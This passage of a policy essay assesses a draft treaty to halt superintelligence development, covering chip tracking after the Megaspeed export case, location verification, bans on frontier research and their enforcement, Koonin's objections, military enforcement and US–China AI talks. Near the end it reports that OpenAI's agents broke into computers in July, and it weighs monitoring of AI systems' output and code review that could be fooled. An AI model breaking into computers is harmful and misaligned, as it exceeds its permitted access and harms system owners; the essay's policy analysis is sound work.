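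Both governments would still have their own intelligence services and would receive everything the treaty's technical staff learned. A veto would also look suspicious, but that suspicion would be a poor substitute for an inspection, especially if the next step might be an attack.

### Megaspeed and the tracking of chips

American export controls have already tested whether a government can keep track of chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. At 2025 prices, that would buy nearly 150,000 H100s.

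American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had broken export controls. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, as Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports. The department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to the case. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Megaspeed was not yet on the list. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

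Investigators have spent about two years on one buyer, Megaspeed, without publicly settling whether it diverted any chips. The draft treaty allows 120 days to register every large cluster in the world. The comparison is a little unfair, because China has no duty to help enforce American export controls, whereas the treaty would put inspectors in Chinese data centres. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government blacklisted it, so lack of information can't explain the whole delay. A treaty would depend on governments acting on what their inspectors found, even when doing so might hurt a valuable company.

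Megaspeed also rented much of its equipment to the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer in China can train a model on chips that never leave Malaysia, so inspectors can't tell from a chip's location who is using it. American rules allowed such rentals until November 2026. The Commerce Department then began requiring licences for any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of AI computing power to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

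Checking a chip's location is technically feasible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with a coded proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, round trip, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not make it travel faster than the cable allows. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so inspectors would have to treat any chip that stops replying as missing.

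Nvidia built a tool that works this way and first planned to offer it as an optional update. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). That is a small share of the total. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for cloud companies that refuse to use the tool (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

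The Chip Security Act, which proposes location checks for exported AI chips, is close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed. Such checks would help track new chips under a future treaty, but would do much less to track older chips that smugglers have already moved.

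### Restricting research

To slow algorithmic progress, the draft forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also forbids research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal.

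*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s unregistered, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

There are some reasons to expect a ban to slow frontier research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Most of them would probably obey the law, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

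If progress were proportional to research effort, cutting that effort to 10% of its current level would slow the improvement in algorithms from threefold a year to about 12% a year. Algorithms would then take 30 years to improve as much as they now do in three. But AI systems may soon do much of the research. A government could run as many copies of such a system as its chips allow, and a program is easier to hide than a laboratory full of people.

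The paper lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce a ban, including ways to find secret projects, monitor known AI companies, check how registered chips are used, and keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. The table shows what each of the main mechanisms could detect and what it would cost.

| Mechanism | What it could detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Secret projects and hidden chips | Some false accusations, and anger from governments whose citizens inform on them |
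| Interviews, searches and intelligence gathering | Secret projects | Surveillance of researchers who have done nothing wrong |
| Sting operations | People willing to join or supply a secret project | Distrust among scientists |
| Resident auditors and AI review of code | Forbidden work inside known companies | Risk to trade secrets |
| Monitoring software on work computers | Forbidden work by known researchers | Privacy at work |
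| Review of research plans and papers | Forbidden research that passes as permitted work | Delay and censorship |
| Tests for unexplained gains in a model's ability | Secret improvements in training methods | Inspectors need access to unreleased models |
| Monitoring of what AI systems write | AI systems doing forbidden research | Users' privacy |

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret AI projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People working on a secret AI project may also report it because they fear what they are building.

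AI review of code might protect companies' secrets better than human auditors could, because the system could report only that a program contained a forbidden training method, without showing anyone the code. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system had been given all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Lie detectors are a worse option because scientists have not established that they are reliable. The CIA and the NSA use them on staff, but a failed test should at most prompt further investigation.

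Restricting research in this way has some precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone discovers it, even in a private laboratory. The courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. AI research would be harder to restrict, because its methods are already in thousands of public papers and a better training method may help a cancer researcher as much as a frontier developer.

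The restrictions could also delay the end of the treaty. Before ending it, governments would want proof that developers can control superintelligence, which requires research on how models learn. Some of that research would probably also show how to make models more capable, so officials would have to decide which parts to allow.

### Koonin's three constraints

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks a treaty like this would fail. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that comprehensive limits on AI development are unworkable because of difficulties with verification, national self-interest and the benefits of AI.

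Koonin argues that AI development is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons development. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and account for uranium, but from outside, a data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and the methods for building a model are public, so he concludes that people can now do AI research at home.

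Koonin's argument is weakest on training a model in a bedroom. Training Koonin's example, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 31 years on the 16 unregistered chips. A developer could rent more chips, but under the treaty they would be in a data centre with inspectors inside, who could tell training from weather forecasting. The argument is stronger for clusters of about a thousand chips and for research that needs fewer than eight.

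He argues that self-interested countries keep agreements only while doing so requires little sacrifice. His main example is climate policy, where governments have repeatedly missed their own targets. AI also brings military power, so countries would be more tempted to cheat as it improved. Authoritarian governments could cheat in secret while democracies complied openly.

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superintelligence would kill its builders too, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. They admit that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death might still try to build it. So their reply depends on leaders sharing their view of the danger, and few seem to now. It does show that the climate comparison is incomplete, since no country's leaders expect their own emissions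 to kill them within a few years.

Koonin's third constraint is that AI brings benefits people can already see, such as faster drug discovery and better diagnosis. Doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers would press their governments to end the restrictions, whereas nuclear weapons never had so many supporters.

The draft treaty would preserve some of the benefits of AI by letting people keep using existing models and build new ones for particular purposes. A hospital, for example, could keep the AI it already has. But patients would lose any treatments that a more capable general model might have discovered. Public support for a pause is fairly high now, but nobody knows whether it would last if patients went without those treatments for ten years.

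Koonin supports narrower measures, such as confidential reporting by American developers, stronger defences against AI attacks, and public money for research into how models work. He also favours agreements against lethal weapons without meaningful human control, attacks on the control of nuclear weapons, and AI that designs biological or chemical weapons. These agreements would require countries to give up less, but they would also be hard to inspect, because a model designing a germ is no easier to detect than a model in training. Koonin suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would catch some attempts to make such germs.

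Koonin's colleagues at the Hoover Institution disagree about what is realistic. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, calls for a rapid US–China détente based on AI arms control.

### Violations and the use of force

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy them with military force.

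These measures could also target countries that never signed. The draft forbids using them as an excuse to seize territory or change a government, and the attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a country insists on building superintelligence, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They argue that governments should make the threat clear in advance so that nobody has to carry it out. They cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

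The most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the countries most able to build superintelligence do. An American attack on a data centre in China, or a Chinese attack on one in Texas, could start a nuclear war. A government that believed it had not broken the ban would have little reason to keep its promise not to retaliate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the risk of war because they think the alternative is extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% should be much more reluctant to take that risk.

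The attacker could also target the wrong building. Suppose intelligence services examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, 10 of which hide forbidden projects. They flag 9 of those 10, but also 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the 59 flagged buildings, about 15%, contain a forbidden project. Inspections could establish which ones do before anyone attacked.

But the draft makes force easier to use than inspection. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, while either could attack on its own if it had "credible evidence". The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the attacker could probably block any penalty. A safer treaty would allow an inspection over the accused country's objection and, except in an emergency, forbid an attack until inspectors had visited or the country had refused to admit them.

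Critics may also object to how much power the treaty would concentrate. Two governments would control the Executive Council, and they could change the treaty for everyone else without a vote. At home, officials would know where all the large clusters were and what leading AI researchers were working on. An authoritarian government could use the same information against its opponents.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think a race would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards, but the draft leaves most domestic safeguards to each government.

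### Leaving the treaty and lifting the ban

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines, and after it left, the remaining members could still attack any project they considered dangerous. A government that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing permission to use them.

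The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban when safety researchers have solved hard problems for years, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They would also want the first superintelligence to come from a project that the whole world could monitor. The treaty's articles don't include these conditions. Since the Executive Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after everyone else thought it was safe to end it.

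### Staged entry and the US–China dialogue

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Registration could also come in stages. For example, sites with more than 100,000 chips could register in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but anyone planning to cheat could use the delay to hide smaller clusters.

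One of their early steps is a hotline between Washington and Beijing, which the two governments have agreed to set up. After the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which use different names for the dialogue but contain the same promises, including another exchange in November.

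Bessent said in November that the work had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. It is unclear whether the exchange due that month took place. Neither government has announced anything that would limit training or require anyone to register chips.

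Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the United States and China can manage, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and trust the other a little more.

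Even the hotline needs more preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which were serious enough to pass on. He suggested including cases in which an AI agent breaks into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The United States still has no general federal law that requires companies to report such incidents.
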